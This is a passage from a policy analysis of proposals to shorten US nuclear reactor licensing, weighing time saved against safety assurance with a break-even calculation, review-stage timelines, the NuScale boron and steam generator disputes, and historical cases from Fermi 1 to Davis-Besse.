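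Some widely quoted figures do not concern licensing. The American Action Forum's *Putting Nuclear Regulatory Costs in Context*, for example, gives an average of $22 million a year in payments to the NRC by plants that are already running.

### A break-even calculation

A single calculation can combine both sides' claims. Joslin and colleagues argue that courts may now require the NRC to weigh costs against benefits, multiplying the cost of an accident by its probability. The example below uses round numbers for illustration, not estimates for any real reactor.

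Suppose a faster review lets a plant open two years early, and each year is worth $100 million in cleaner air, cheaper power and lower financing costs. The gain is $200 million. Suppose also that a severe accident would cost $200 billion, close to the 21.5 trillion yen that Japan's government estimated for Fukushima in 2016, and that the plant runs for 60 years. Then the break-even point is:

added yearly chance of an accident = $200 million ÷ ($200 billion × 60) = about 1.7 in 100,000

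If the weaker review raises the yearly chance of a severe accident by more than this, the expected loss exceeds the gain. The threshold is lenient for a single plant, because it is higher than the entire core damage frequency of a conventional reactor and because most core damage would cost far less than $200 billion.

Suppose ten plants share a design that the NRC reviews once. Any flaw the review missed is in all ten, so the threshold falls tenfold if only the first plant opens early. If all ten open two years early, the gain also grows tenfold and the threshold returns to where it was. Each row below changes one part of the original example.

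| Change | Break-even added chance per year |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1.7 in 100,000 |
| The review saves six months | 0.4 in 100,000 |
| An earlier year is worth $20 million | 0.3 in 100,000 |
| An earlier year is worth $2 billion | 33 in 100,000 |
| An accident costs $20 billion | 17 in 100,000 |
| An accident costs $1 trillion | 0.3 in 100,000 |
| Ten plants share the design and one opens early | 0.17 in 100,000 |
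| Ten plants share the design and all open early | 1.7 in 100,000 |

The length of a plant's life is hardly in dispute, and technical choices such as discounting matter less than the other inputs. Discounting future accident costs at 3 percent a year roughly doubles the threshold. The value of starting a plant a year earlier is much more contentious. At $10 million per life and the death rates above, replacing coal would be worth nearly $2 billion a year, while replacing wind would be worth almost nothing. Faster licensing is also worth nothing if something other than the license is delaying the plant. NuScale's first US project collapsed in November 2023, ten months after the NRC certified the design, because it didn't have enough buyers for its power.

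The cost of an accident is also disputed. Supporters can point out that a small reactor contains less radioactive material, so its worst accident should cost less. Critics can add the cost of shutting other plants, which might raise the total well above Fukushima's.

The deepest disagreement is over how much risk a faster review would add. That risk comes from flaws that a design's claimed accident frequency leaves out, so a claimed frequency of 1 in 17 million does not show that the added risk is almost zero, as a supporter might argue. In the earlier example of 100 applications, a hurried review raised the share of approved designs with a serious flaw from 1.1 to 3.2 percent. If such a flaw adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a severe accident, the hurried review adds about 0.21 in 100,000 on average. The faster review is then clearly worthwhile for a single plant, but slightly harmful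 if ten plants share the design and only one opens early. If the flaw adds only 1 in 100,000, the faster review is worthwhile in both cases. No operating record is long enough to show which figure is more accurate.

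## Which steps of a review can be shortened, and what each one catches

To take a year or more off a review, the NRC has to shorten particular steps. How much this reduces safety assurance depends on whether people spend the step examining the reactor for the first time, rechecking earlier work, or waiting.

*Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026), a Columbia University study of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), collects the milestone dates of new-reactor reviews since 2000. Meserve is a former chairman of the NRC. The table below uses the study's figures to break down the reviews of six early site permits and two construction permits. The construction permits were for Kairos Power's Hermes and Hermes 2, small test reactors of the same type.

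| Stage (months) | Site permits, average | Hermes, 2023 | Hermes 2, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptance to nearly final safety evaluation | 28.3 | 14.4 | 8.7 |
| Nearly final evaluation to ACRS report | 2.4 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| ACRS report to final safety evaluation | 2.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Final safety evaluation to permit | 11.5 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Total | 45.0 | 24.4 | 14.3 |

In each column, the staff's technical work took about 60 percent of the time, and a quarter or slightly more passed after the staff published their final safety findings. Combined licenses took longer, 85 months on average, but their time is harder to divide into steps because some companies changed their plans during the review. The utility Dominion, for example, switched to a different reactor partway through its application and later switched back.

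### The outside experts

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) has up to 15 part-time members. NRC staff mostly check an application rule by rule, while the committee considers how the whole reactor would behave. Congress gave the committee its legal role in 1957, after a dispute over a reactor in Michigan.

Some of the committee's early reviews changed reactor designs. In 1959 it said it could not consider the organic-cooled Piqua reactor free of "undue public hazard" without a more substantial containment, which the applicant agreed to add. In its 1964 review of the Connecticut Yankee plant, the committee warned that a control rod could shoot out of the core and make the reactor's power surge. Designers then changed large water-cooled reactors to prevent such accidents.

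Recent findings are less dramatic, though the boron problem in NuScale's first design was real. For the Grand Gulf site, the committee told NRC staff to be more explicit about the danger from explosions on the Mississippi River, and the staff obtained further analysis from the applicant. The committee recommended no action on the other five site permits and no changes to the staff's evaluations of the two Hermes reactors. In its report for fiscal 2023, it said that the NRC had adopted or would adopt about 85 percent of that year's recommendations in full and the rest in part. This shows that the staff take the committee's advice seriously, but it doesn't measure how much safer the advice made any reactor.

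Bowen and colleagues estimated the time the committee adds by measuring the gap between the nearly final safety evaluation and the committee's report. The gap averaged 2.9 percent of total licensing time for combined licenses, 5.3 percent for site permits and 11.3 percent for the two construction permits, hence their range of 3 to 11 percent.

This is close to a minimum because it leaves out earlier subcommittee meetings, the staff's preparation and most of the time spent responding to the committee. For combined licenses, the final evaluation came an average of 4.3 months after the committee's report, based on the study's figures for individual projects, although the study's text gives an average of 10.9 months. Counting all 4.3 months would raise the committee's share from 3 to 8 percent. But the gap was no shorter when the committee had made no recommendations, so the committee probably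 did not cause most of it.

The low percentages also reflect how long the other steps took. A committee review of 2.5 months takes up 3 percent of an 85-month process but 14 percent of an 18-month one. As the NRC shortens other steps, the committee will look like a larger obstacle even if its review takes no longer.

One remedy is to run the committee's review at the same time as other steps. Finan reports that legal, management and committee reviews have at times taken about a third of the schedule for a safety evaluation. The NRC's first schedule for TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming allowed 27 months, including nine between the nearly final evaluation and the final one. The agency planned to cut those nine months to four by overlapping the reviews, and it allowed only one month for a reactor at the Clinch River site in Tennessee. Finan wants overlapping reviews to become standard practice.

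Overlapping the steps keeps all the reviewers, so it should reduce assurance much less than removing some of them would. But a late finding leaves little time to act. At Grand Gulf, the staff took 3.7 months after the committee's report to get the extra analysis and finish their evaluation. With a one-month gap, they would have had to miss the schedule or leave the question for later.

Burdick and colleagues would narrow the committee's work because they think much of it duplicates the staff's. They cite NuScale's first certification, for which the committee held some 40 meetings totaling about 440 hours. Bowen and colleagues estimate an average cost of $183,000 to $245,000 per committee report, not counting the time of NRC staff or applicants. At that rate, the 27 reports related to NuScale would have cost $5 million to $7 million, although the committee doesn't bill applicants for individual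 reviews. Among its complaints, NuScale said the committee's approach had worked because no other advanced design was under review at the time, and that it might not work for several at once.

Both sides would let the committee skip applications that repeat an approved design, but they disagree about who should decide. Burdick and colleagues would have the committee review only the applications that the NRC refers to it. Bowen and colleagues would let the committee decline a review, as the NRC proposed to Congress in 1975. They argue that the commissioners have less technical breadth than the committee and would rely on advice from staff, who may prefer that nobody examine their work. Letting the committee decide seems safer, because the staff whose work is under review would have less influence over whether the review happens.

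Congress has been moving toward limiting reviews by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS). In July 2026 Representative Kathy Castor, a Democrat, objected to a bill that would have let the committee review applications only when the NRC told it to, according to *House Subcommittee Advances Six Nuclear Bills to Streamline NRC Licensing*, from the office of Rep. Scott Peters. The House has since passed the bill. *Chairman Guthrie Applauds House Passage of Six Bills*, from the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, summarizes the bill as giving the ACRS new flexibility to decline issues that do not merit its attention. Unless the bill becomes law, the ACRS must still report on every application for a construction permit or operating license. The NRC's November 2026 rule can therefore narrow the ACRS's reviews of those applications but not eliminate them. The ACRS's chairman, Greg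 Halnon, endorsed that rule in a release carried by Newsroom America.

The bill would also steer the committee toward issues that are novel and directly related to reactor design. That focus suits a problem like NuScale's boron, but the river explosions at Grand Gulf were a hazard of the site. Even the tenth copy of a safe reactor could be built on a hazardous site, so a test of novelty should cover the site as well as the design.

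### Hearings without an opponent

The strongest case for dropping a step is for the mandatory hearing, which the NRC must hold even when nobody objects to a reactor. Only the applicant and the NRC staff take part, and the commissioners usually preside. Because the hearing starts after the staff finish their review, each month of hearing delays the license by a month.

Burdick and colleagues found that mandatory hearings between 2009 and 2023 took four to seven months, most often six, and that none reached a different conclusion from the staff's. In June 2025, nine former commissioners told the leaders of two congressional committees in a letter that Congress could "safely eliminate" the hearing requirement. Doing so would save about three to six months and millions of dollars, according to Nuclear News' *Former NRC commissioners lend support to efforts to eliminate mandatory hearings* (2025).

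The former commissioners argue that the reasons for requiring these hearings have disappeared. When Congress created the requirement in 1957, no commercial reactor was operating, the agency that licensed reactors also promoted them, and the public saw little of its work. People can now read applications and staff evaluations online. Meserve, who defends the ACRS, also signed the letter calling for an end to the hearings. It makes sense to keep the committee's review and drop the hearings because the committee brings expertise that the staff may lack, while the commissioners mostly question the staff about work the committee has already examined.

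Staff may prepare more carefully when they expect to defend their work in public, so a hearing could be useful even if it doesn't change the conclusion. Burdick and colleagues' count would miss that benefit. The former commissioners had "no doubt" that the NRC would still hold public meetings on new kinds of reactors and reject applications when necessary, but the law would no longer require those meetings. Dropping the hearing would probably lose little for a familiar design and somewhat more for a new one.

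The hearing for Hermes took about four months, but the hearing for Hermes 2, which relied on written documents, took 10 weeks. If the NRC keeps to the written process, abolishing the hearing would save two or three months rather than six. The House has passed a bill to abolish the hearing. Representative Kim Schrier, a sponsor of the bill, said in July 2026 that such hearings had delayed three advanced-reactor applications that nobody opposed.

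### Hearings with an opponent

In a contested hearing, an outsider can introduce evidence that neither the company nor the staff wanted to raise. To get one, a challenger must show a direct interest in the case and support the objection with facts or expert opinion. The parties then exchange documents, submit written testimony and usually attend an oral hearing.

Burdick and colleagues say a hearing can take a year or more after the staff finish the relevant document. In a case over a proposed reactor at North Anna in Virginia, the company's first disclosure listed 880 documents. Burdick and colleagues propose a simpler procedure, with less document exchange and a limited oral hearing, and expect it to take a few months.

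The NRC's October 2026 rule keeps more of the process but sets dates for it. Under the rule, the NRC aims to finish most cases in about a year and the simplest in about six months, according to Newsroom America. Starting hearings during the staff review cuts waiting time without removing a check, but it can create extra work because the parties may argue over a design that the company then changes.

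Other proposals would reduce the number of challengers. People who live within a certain distance of a proposed reactor can currently challenge it without proving that it would harm them. Finan suggests that opponents of an advanced reactor should have to show a concrete injury, since some new designs pose less danger beyond the site. That could save more time than a faster procedure, but it would exclude some people who have found a real problem. Neither Finan nor Burdick and colleagues count how often challengers have found such problems, so it is unknown how much excluding them would reduce safety.

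### Votes by the commissioners

The NRC's internal procedures give commissioners 18 to 60 days to vote on a policy or rule proposed by the staff. Stein calculated in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, a Breakthrough Institute essay, that votes have taken an average of 270 days since 2019 and that commissioners cast only 20 percent of them on time. The vote on an emergency-planning rule for advanced reactors took more than 18 months.

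These figures do not cover votes on individual licenses, so the 270 days can't be added to the length of a reactor review. The delays still affect applicants, who may have to design around old rules or seek exemptions while a new rule is pending. For licenses, Finan complains that the NRC's published schedules leave out the Commission's final review, and she proposes a default target of 30 days.

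A commissioner may need more than 60 days to study a difficult rule, but Stein says that some use delay to block a proposal. The Commission needs three members to act, so when only three are in office, any one can stop a decision by not voting. Blocking a decision this way adds nothing to safety assurance, and a voting deadline would prevent it without taking time from technical reviewers. The deadline would have to require a yes or no vote, because otherwise it would put pressure on commissioners to approve.

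### Questions, audits and early talks

NRC staff do most of the original checking during their technical review, which also involves some avoidable delay. The NRC's public meeting policy requires staff and applicants to hold nearly all substantive conversations about an application in public, with at least 10 days' notice. Burdick and colleagues want Congress to allow private meetings, so that a short phone call could replace a formal question. The NRC could publish summaries afterward.

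A phone call between NRC staff and the applicant can settle which valve a drawing refers to, but it can't supply missing test data. It also leaves a less complete record for the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the hearing judges and the public, who depend on written questions and answers to see what worried the staff. Private calls would therefore do little to weaken safety assurance if the NRC used them to clear up misunderstandings and kept every safety finding on the written record.

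In an audit, staff examine a company's supporting calculations directly instead of asking about them in writing, and can then send a short request to confirm what they saw. The NRC says longer audits and these requests helped it finish an environmental review in 17 months. Applicants still see room for improvement. In interviews that McGuire summarized for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, communication and project management were major themes in 2025, as in 2023.

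A company can also settle questions before it applies. It can ask the NRC for a readiness assessment, in which staff list the gaps in a draft application, or submit a report on one of its methods and receive a formal safety evaluation of it. The NRC describes both options in slides from 2026. An early evaluation keeps the check but moves it before the start of the time allowed for the review, when changing the design is cheaper. The total time may not fall, although a better application should prevent some repeated work.

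Collecting weather data adds another wait that official review times omit. Under NRC guidance, a company should collect 12 months of measurements at the site before it applies for a construction permit, and 24 months for a combined license without an early site permit. Companies have typically built a tower to take these measurements. Burdick and colleagues would let companies use records from nearby airports, weather stations or nuclear plants, or send some of the data later. At a site beside an existing plant, a new tower would probably duplicate existing measurements. Where local terrain alters the wind, an airport's records could lead to wrong estimates of how a release of radioactive material would spread.

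For microreactors that copy an approved design, Burdick and colleagues go much further, proposing either a decision within three months or a general license that lets a company build, without applying, at any site that meets preset criteria. Both options rely on the first review being sound, so an error in it would reach more sites before anyone checked again.

### Environmental review

Burdick and colleagues would exempt new reactors from the National Environmental Policy Act altogether. They cite an earlier Columbia study, which found that the NRC predicted no "large" environmental harm from any reactor it reviewed for a license in the 2000s and 2010s. The moderate harms it predicted were mostly from new transmission lines and traffic. Dozens of other federal and state environmental laws would still apply, but an exemption could end the comparison of alternative sites and the study of a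 plant's effects combined with those of other projects. Burdick and colleagues regard those studies as well understood or unnecessary.

Finan prefers to reuse earlier findings. After a full environmental impact statement for Hermes predicted small impacts, the NRC wrote only a shorter assessment for Hermes 2 and finished it 8.5 months faster. Reusing findings keeps reviewers focused on what has changed, and they miss little if the earlier findings still apply.

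The staff do the environmental and safety reviews at the same time, so shortening the environmental work speeds up a license only if that work would otherwise finish last. For Hermes 2, it finished about six weeks after the safety evaluation, and a much shorter environmental assessment would have saved only those six weeks.

### Where the time went

The table groups the steps by the main activity in each. Some steps overlap, so their durations do not add up to the length of a review.

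| Step | Mainly | Typical duration before the latest reforms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commission votes on policies and rules | Waiting | 270 days on average, outside individual reviews |
| Notice of public meetings with an applicant | Waiting | At least 10 days each |
| Mandatory hearing | Repeated checking | 4 to 7 months, later about 10 weeks |
| Legal and management reviews | Repeated checking | With the ACRS, up to a third of a safety review |
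| ACRS review of a repeated design | Repeated checking, except for the site | No separate figure |
| ACRS review of a new design | Original checking of the whole reactor | 1.4 to 3.1 months for the Hermes reactors |
| Contested hearing | Original checking by outsiders | A year or more |
| Environmental review | Original checking, mostly of matters other than reactor safety | 17 months in a fast recent case |
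| Staff technical review | Original checking, with waits for answers | About 60 percent of total time |

Of the complete reviews, Hermes has the clearest breakdown of time by step. The staff's technical work took 59 percent of the 24.4 months, the ACRS review 13 percent and the mandatory hearing about 16 percent. The remaining 12 percent or so went to finishing the safety evaluation and waiting for the environmental statement. The milestone dates do not show how much of the time for technical work was spent waiting for the company's answers.

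For a review like that one, the NRC could save several months without asking its engineers to check less. The same steps may not be enough to bring a longer review down to 18 months. NuScale's first safety review took 41 months from acceptance to the final evaluation. Even if legal, management and ACRS reviews had taken a third of that time, removing them would have left about 27 months. The NRC would still have had to cut nine months from the technical review, through better applications, fewer needless questions or less checking.

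## What earlier attempts to speed up reviews achieved

The NRC had been trying to shorten its technical reviews for years before the 2025 order. Most design and combined license reviews since the 1990s had either overrun their schedules or used a great many staff hours, according to the agency's study of the NuScale case. The NRC first tried setting a deadline and keeping to it. In 2018 the staff finished their safety evaluation of the APR1400, a large South Korean reactor, on a 42-month schedule, and they gave NuScale's first design, the US600, the same schedule.

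The NRC staff issued the NuScale evaluation on August 28, 2020, about a month early. Meeting the deadline was an achievement, because the US600 was the first small modular reactor the NRC had reviewed and NuScale was still redesigning parts of it. The staff and NuScale tracked 29 "highly challenging issues" and took disputes over them to senior managers, which the NRC thinks settled them sooner. But one of the most serious issues was still unresolved in the last summer of the review, and the NRC left others for whichever company later applied to build a plant.

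### The boron problem

After an accident, the boron that helps keep a NuScale core shut down can become unevenly spread through the cooling water. When the emergency cooling valves open, water boils in the core, and the steam condenses on cooler surfaces and runs back. Boiling leaves most of the boron behind, so the returning water contains almost none. Within a few hours, the water around the core can become too dilute to prevent a nuclear reaction. This water is harmless while it stays outside the core. But if an operator pumped in more water to return the plant to normal, the flow could push the dilute water into the core, where the reaction could restart suddenly and damage the fuel.

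NuScale did not evaluate boron dilution after actuation of the emergency core cooling system until it was answering a formal question from NRC staff, according to *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation Boron Dilution Events* (Lu, 2020), a report by an NRC reviewer. On June 1, 2020, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) wrote that it could not reach a final conclusion on the design's safety until NuScale resolved the problem. The staff quoted that sentence in their reply, *NuScale Area of Focus* (NRC, 2020), eight weeks before they issued the safety evaluation.

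NuScale added holes to help the water mix and changed the settings at which emergency cooling starts. These changes dealt with the period before the emergency valves open, but once the valves open, the water level falls below the holes. In its *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (July 29, 2020), the ACRS still found reasonable assurance of safety and recommended approval. It left the remaining danger to a future license applicant, who would have to develop procedures for restoring normal cooling, and asked to review the strategy behind them. It also warned that nobody could yet validate NuScale's very low risk figures with confidence, mainly because the risk assessment did not properly cover these accidents.

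Lu formally refused to concur with several sections of the safety evaluation. Lu estimated that the added core damage frequency was between 1 in 3 million and 1 in 30,000 per year. Lu assumed that emergency cooling starts at least once in 1,000 years, that the reactor is vulnerable for a third of each fuel cycle, and that operators take the wrong action between once in 100 times and once in 1,000. Those inputs give at most 1 in 300,000, a tenth of Lu's upper estimate. Even the upper estimate met the NRC's goal of 1 in 10,000, but it would have made this supposedly safer reactor riskier than a conventional one.

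The staff reached the opposite conclusion in their own analysis. In a reply to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the NRC (2022) wrote that boron dilution was unlikely to lead to core damage and did not contribute significantly to risk. The committee took a middle position, supporting approval but wanting the risk assessment updated. Even after the approval, one of its members recommended ways to evaluate the added risk, in the ACRS's *Boron Dilution Events in the NuScale Power Module* (October 2020).

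### Sequencing, or saving the date?

The NRC's certification rule, *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023), formally left three other issues open. The most important concerned the steam generators. In an early version of its application, NuScale said a device at the inlet of each tube ruled out unstable surges of water and steam. In the next version, it said the device kept surges within acceptable limits, and in a later one, only that the device made them less likely. The NRC staff noticed the gaps after writing their nearly final evaluation. NuScale had tested the device only with steady forward flow. If surges broke it, the damage could spread to several tubes and interfere with emergency cooling.

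The table shows what happened to the postponed work when NuScale applied for approval of its more powerful US460. The outcomes come from the 2025 letter of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards.

| Issue | How the NRC left it for the US600 | Outcome for the US460 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surges in the steam generators | Open | A limit on time spent in unstable conditions, plus tube inspections |
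| Leaks while sampling gas after an accident | Open | A device that prevents combustion, so no sampling is necessary |
| Gaps in a radiation shield wall | Open | Not discussed in the letter |
| Reliability of the emergency valves | Approved, with more tests to follow | Tests completed; committee satisfied |
| Boron after the emergency valves open | Resolved, with recovery procedures to follow | More mixing holes, and baskets of boron that dissolve in the water |

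Leaving the steam generator issue until later looks reasonable. The NRC said plainly that NuScale had not shown compliance, and it withheld the legal protection that certification gives to settled parts of a design. Nobody could have built the plant without solving the problem. More time would not have helped much, because NuScale had yet to run the tests needed to provide the missing evidence. The issue was still open when the certification rule came out 29 months after the safety evaluation. Even so, some committee members thought NuScale should have finished the work before it got any approval.

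The boron decision is harder to defend. The NRC listed the problem as resolved, although the committee had asked for a stronger technical basis for the recovery strategy. In 2025 the committee referred to "return-to-power concerns that remained from the US600 design". Lu had suggested in 2020 that NuScale add a passive system to supply extra boron, and the US460 has one. This suggests that the dissent identified a worthwhile improvement, though it doesn't prove that the first design was unsafe or that Lu's risk estimate was right.

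There is no direct evidence that managers cut the boron analysis short to meet the date, and Lu thought NuScale could add a fix and still win approval on schedule. But a schedule that ends with the safety evaluation gives everyone a reason to move unfinished work to the next application, and the NRC still counts the review as on time. In this case the postponement put nobody at risk, because no one built a US600. NuScale's first customer had planned to use the larger modules.

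Another dispute arose after the approval, when John Ma, a senior structural engineer at the NRC, argued in a formal dissent that the reactor building was vulnerable to earthquakes. The Union of Concerned Scientists took up his case in *The NRC Must Act* (2022). The agency's top staff official ordered the reviewers to document their evaluation and, if necessary, consider reopening the approval. They concluded that the design was adequate (Insurance Journal, 2022). They may well have been right, but safety assurance depends on reasoning that others can check, and the staff were still documenting theirs almost two years after the approval.

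### Smaller teams and effort scaled to risk

The NRC's study attributed the poor match between effort and risk in the NuScale review partly to the staff splitting the work among many branches, where reviewers did not always know how much their part mattered to the safety of the whole reactor. The company and the staff also spent much of the review agreeing on the risk information itself, and that agreement came too late to guide the rest of the work.

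Reviewers normally assume that any one active safety component may fail when needed. In a prominent decision based on risk, the commissioners told them in July 2019 not to assume this for a small valve in NuScale's design that keeps the emergency system from opening too early. NuScale later complained that it had not seen the staff apply the same reasoning elsewhere. The staff disagreed, and cited their treatment of a dropped reactor module. The valve decision shows that scaling a review to risk can change what a design must withstand, as well as how long reviewers spend checking it.

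For later applications, the NRC proposed a small core team of specialists that would start work before the company applied, identify the features most important to safety and follow design changes through the review. It also began giving each applicant a schedule and an estimate of staff hours. Hermes was an early case. The table gives the results from the NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies*, which lists savings in effort as percentages of the agency's estimates.

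| Safety review | Planned months | Actual months | Resources below estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hermes construction permit | 21 | 18 | 6% |
| Hermes 2 construction permit | 14 | 10 | 43% |
| Abilene Christian University research reactor | 22 | 21 | 13% |
| NuScale US460 design approval | 24 | 22 | 8% |
| TerraPower construction permit | 27 | 18 | 11% |

Every review finished early and under its estimate. The table counts months only up to the safety evaluation, so the two Hermes permits took about six and four months longer than it shows. Voluntary reform explains only part of TerraPower's result, because the NRC shortened that schedule to 19 months in response to the 2025 order.

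Beating an estimate is weak evidence of efficiency if the estimate was generous. In *NRC Licensing Efficiency Initiatives Update*, a memo by two senior NRC managers, Kock and Bowman (2025) acknowledged that the agency's estimates for operating reactors still had "conservatisms." A fairer comparison is between NuScale's two designs, whose safety reviews took 41 and 22 months. Much of the time saved came from building on the first review. The second application was also far better, and the ACRS called it complete and well documented. The Hermes 2 review likewise benefited from the work on Hermes. None of these cases shows how quickly a small team could review an unfamiliar commercial reactor for a combined license.

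### Results, targets and estimates

The NRC's later efficiency figures cover both completed and planned work. The license renewal figure below comes from the agency's efficiency page, and the others come from Kock and Bowman.

| Figure | What it refers to | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18% less time, 6% fewer hours | Requests from operating reactors, after one year of a new scheduling method | Result |
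| 8–18% less time, 11–52% fewer hours | Four kinds of routine request from operating reactors, 2023 to 2025 | Result |
| At least 15% less time and fewer hours | Schedules and budgets that staff set for new reviews | Target |
| Under 14,000 hours | A license renewal, if the application is good and the company answers promptly | Target with conditions |
| 500 hours | Lower estimates for two requests from operating plants | Estimate |

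The first row shows the broadest measured result. Review time fell three times as much as effort, so the NRC probably removed more waiting than work. But the reviews were mostly of changes to existing licenses, so they provide little evidence about new reactors.

The 15 percent target dates from June 2025, a month after the order. According to the NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*, staff must set the schedule and resources for 80 percent of licensing actions at least 15 percent below the official milestone or the historical average, whichever is shorter. If similar reviews used to take 10,000 hours, staff would now plan for 8,500, but the NRC would not have saved any hours until staff finished a review in that time.

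Staff tried out a method of scaling effort to risk on two applications, and it lowered the initial estimates by 320 and 180 hours. Kock and Bowman call this "saving" 500 hours, although the hours are only estimates and the NRC had not yet put the method into use. At $337 an hour, 500 hours would cost about $170,000, and the 14,000 hours cited for license renewals would cost about $4.7 million. The renewal figure is what the NRC expects under good conditions, not an average of completed reviews.

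### Why Congress and the White House wanted more

By 2025, after voluntary reform, the NRC regularly met its schedules and had reviewed some small or repeated designs quickly. The schedules were still long. Under the 2019 act, the NRC had set milestones of 42 months for an operating or combined license for a water-cooled reactor and 36 months for other types. The Nuclear Energy Institute had asked for less than two years and $10 million. It pointed out that Congress wanted two government-backed demonstration reactors running by 2027, which a three-year review would make difficult. The NRC replied that it could set a shorter schedule for a particular application, as it had for Hermes, but it did not adopt the lower general targets.

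The timing was also bad for the agency. When Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in mid-2024, the NRC had issued only one of the permits in the table above, the one for Hermes. Investors and politicians remembered the AP1000's licensing, which Finan describes as a decade-long process that made them doubt nuclear power could arrive in time to be useful. The milestones set after the order were about 47 percent shorter on average than the old ones, a much larger cut than the NRC had made on its own. The agency's defenders can fairly say that its reforms were starting to work when the order came, though critics can reply that it had taken until then to show this.

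Neither side could cite a measure of whether faster reviews were as good as slower ones. The indicators that Kock and Bowman describe track whether staff accept applications on time, finish drafts on time and stay within their hours. Their questions for judging a reform cover consistency, public confidence and cost, but not flaws that reviewers missed. The NRC came closest to assessing quality in its 2022 study of the NuScale review, which drew on more than 40 comments from staff and managers who had done the work. These staff and managers judged that they had generally been reliable.

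## Cases where schedule or cost pressure changed a nuclear safety decision

Official inquiries into decisions that went wrong provide the most direct evidence of how pressure affects nuclear safety decisions. Investigators interviewed the people involved and read their memos, so they could often establish what a regulator knew when it made its decision.

### Fermi 1

In January 1956 a consortium of utilities applied to build Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled reactor about 35 miles from the center of Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, both regulated and promoted nuclear power. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) told the AEC in an internal report that there was "insufficient information" to be sure the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. According to Bowen and colleagues, the committee also doubted that the consortium could resolve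 this uncertainty on its proposed schedule, and it recommended more experiments with reactors of this type.

The consortium agreed to run tests, and in August the commissioners voted three to one for a construction permit. They called the permit "conditional" because the consortium had to resolve the safety concerns before it could operate the reactor. The AEC refused to give the committee's report to Michigan's governor and offered it to Congress's atomic energy committee only in confidence.

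Labor unions challenged the permit and lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). Justice Brennan wrote for the Court that it could not assume the AEC would exceed its powers when deciding whether to license operation. The AEC did not license high-power operation until December 1965, after more than two years of tests at very low power.

On October 5, 1966, two of the reactor's fuel assemblies partly melted while operators were raising the power. A piece of zirconium had broken loose below the core and blocked 97 percent of the coolant flow to those assemblies, according to Touran (2022), a nuclear engineer. Workers cleaned up the damage and restarted the reactor several years later.

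The zirconium that caused the damage was part of a protective lining, ultimately judged unnecessary, that engineers installed in 1959 in case a total loss of coolant flow melted the core. They later concluded that a total loss of flow was impossible and did not replace the missing lining, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof*. The concern that the ACRS raised in 1956 was not the direct cause. The committee had warned only that too little was known about the reactor, a warning general enough to cover almost any unexpected problem.

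A later decision is more closely connected to the accident. In June and August 1966, workers measured abnormally high sodium temperatures above some fuel assemblies. They suspected a blockage, moved some assemblies to investigate, and raised the power again.

Fermi 1 is therefore weak evidence that hurried permits cause accidents, but better evidence of how a regulator under pressure can handle missing information. The AEC did not find the committee wrong, but it let construction begin and left the committee's objection to be resolved later.

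### Licensing before Three Mile Island

The Kemeny Commission, the presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, explained why such postponement is risky. A reactor's full safety review took place only at the operating-license stage, after the owner had spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars, and the commission thought reviewers might then hesitate to order major changes.

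It also found the NRC "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it neglected overall safety. When a problem affected many plants, the staff could label it "generic" and license each plant without solving it. In 1976 the ACRS recommended further study of possible accidents, including improbable ones, before Three Mile Island's second reactor began commercial operation. The staff classified this as a generic issue, and the reactor got its license two years later with the issue unresolved.

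In September 1977, a valve stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators shut off emergency cooling water too early. An NRC inspector spent about five months trying to get colleagues to take the mistake seriously, then went directly to two commissioners. They met him one week before operators at Three Mile Island made much the same mistake. A relief valve there stuck open and the reactor lost coolant for more than two hours, while the operators held back emergency water because they thought the system was too full.

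Little radiation escaped, and the commission expected few if any deaths from cancer. It estimated the direct cost at $1 billion to $2 billion. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), a review of eight investigations, noted that the NRC had known of many of the deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important.

The Kemeny Commission criticized the NRC for letting licensing take up its attention when it had no systematic way to learn from operating plants. The Commission did not show that anyone ignored the inspector to meet a licensing date. Its criticism is relevant today because the NRC must now handle many applications at once with fewer people.

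Some of the failures came from the rules for safety reviews, not from the speed of the reviews. NRC rules required applicants to analyze accidents with a single equipment failure, but not accidents in which two systems failed independently. The relief valve and the second valve behind it also escaped close review. Neither counted as "safety-related", because the other valve could block the flow. A slower review under the same rules would probably have missed both valves.

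### The December 31 date at Davis-Besse

The best-documented case happened later, at Davis-Besse. In early 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of the nozzles, the metal tubes that carry control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. If such a crack went all the way around, the pressure inside the vessel could shoot the nozzle out, and the reactor would lose cooling water through the hole.

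In August the NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by December 31, or to explain why they could safely wait. Reactors had to shut down for the inspection. By November, ten of the twelve reactors in this group had passed an inspection or had plans to shut down in time. The NRC gave another, D.C. Cook 2 in Michigan, 19 more days. FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it refueled the reactor at the end of March.

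The evidence against waiting was strong. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracks, and three had the dangerous kind. FirstEnergy itself estimated that one to nine nozzles at Davis-Besse were leaking. The plant's license prohibited such leaks, and a confirmed leak would have required a complete shutdown within 30 hours.

NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse reactor by December 31. The director of the office responsible for reactors wrote that adequate protection of the public could not be assured without the inspections. The agency's lawyers did not object, and the draft went to the commissioners on November 21. The NRC's Office of the Inspector General (2002) reconstructed the events that followed in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head*.

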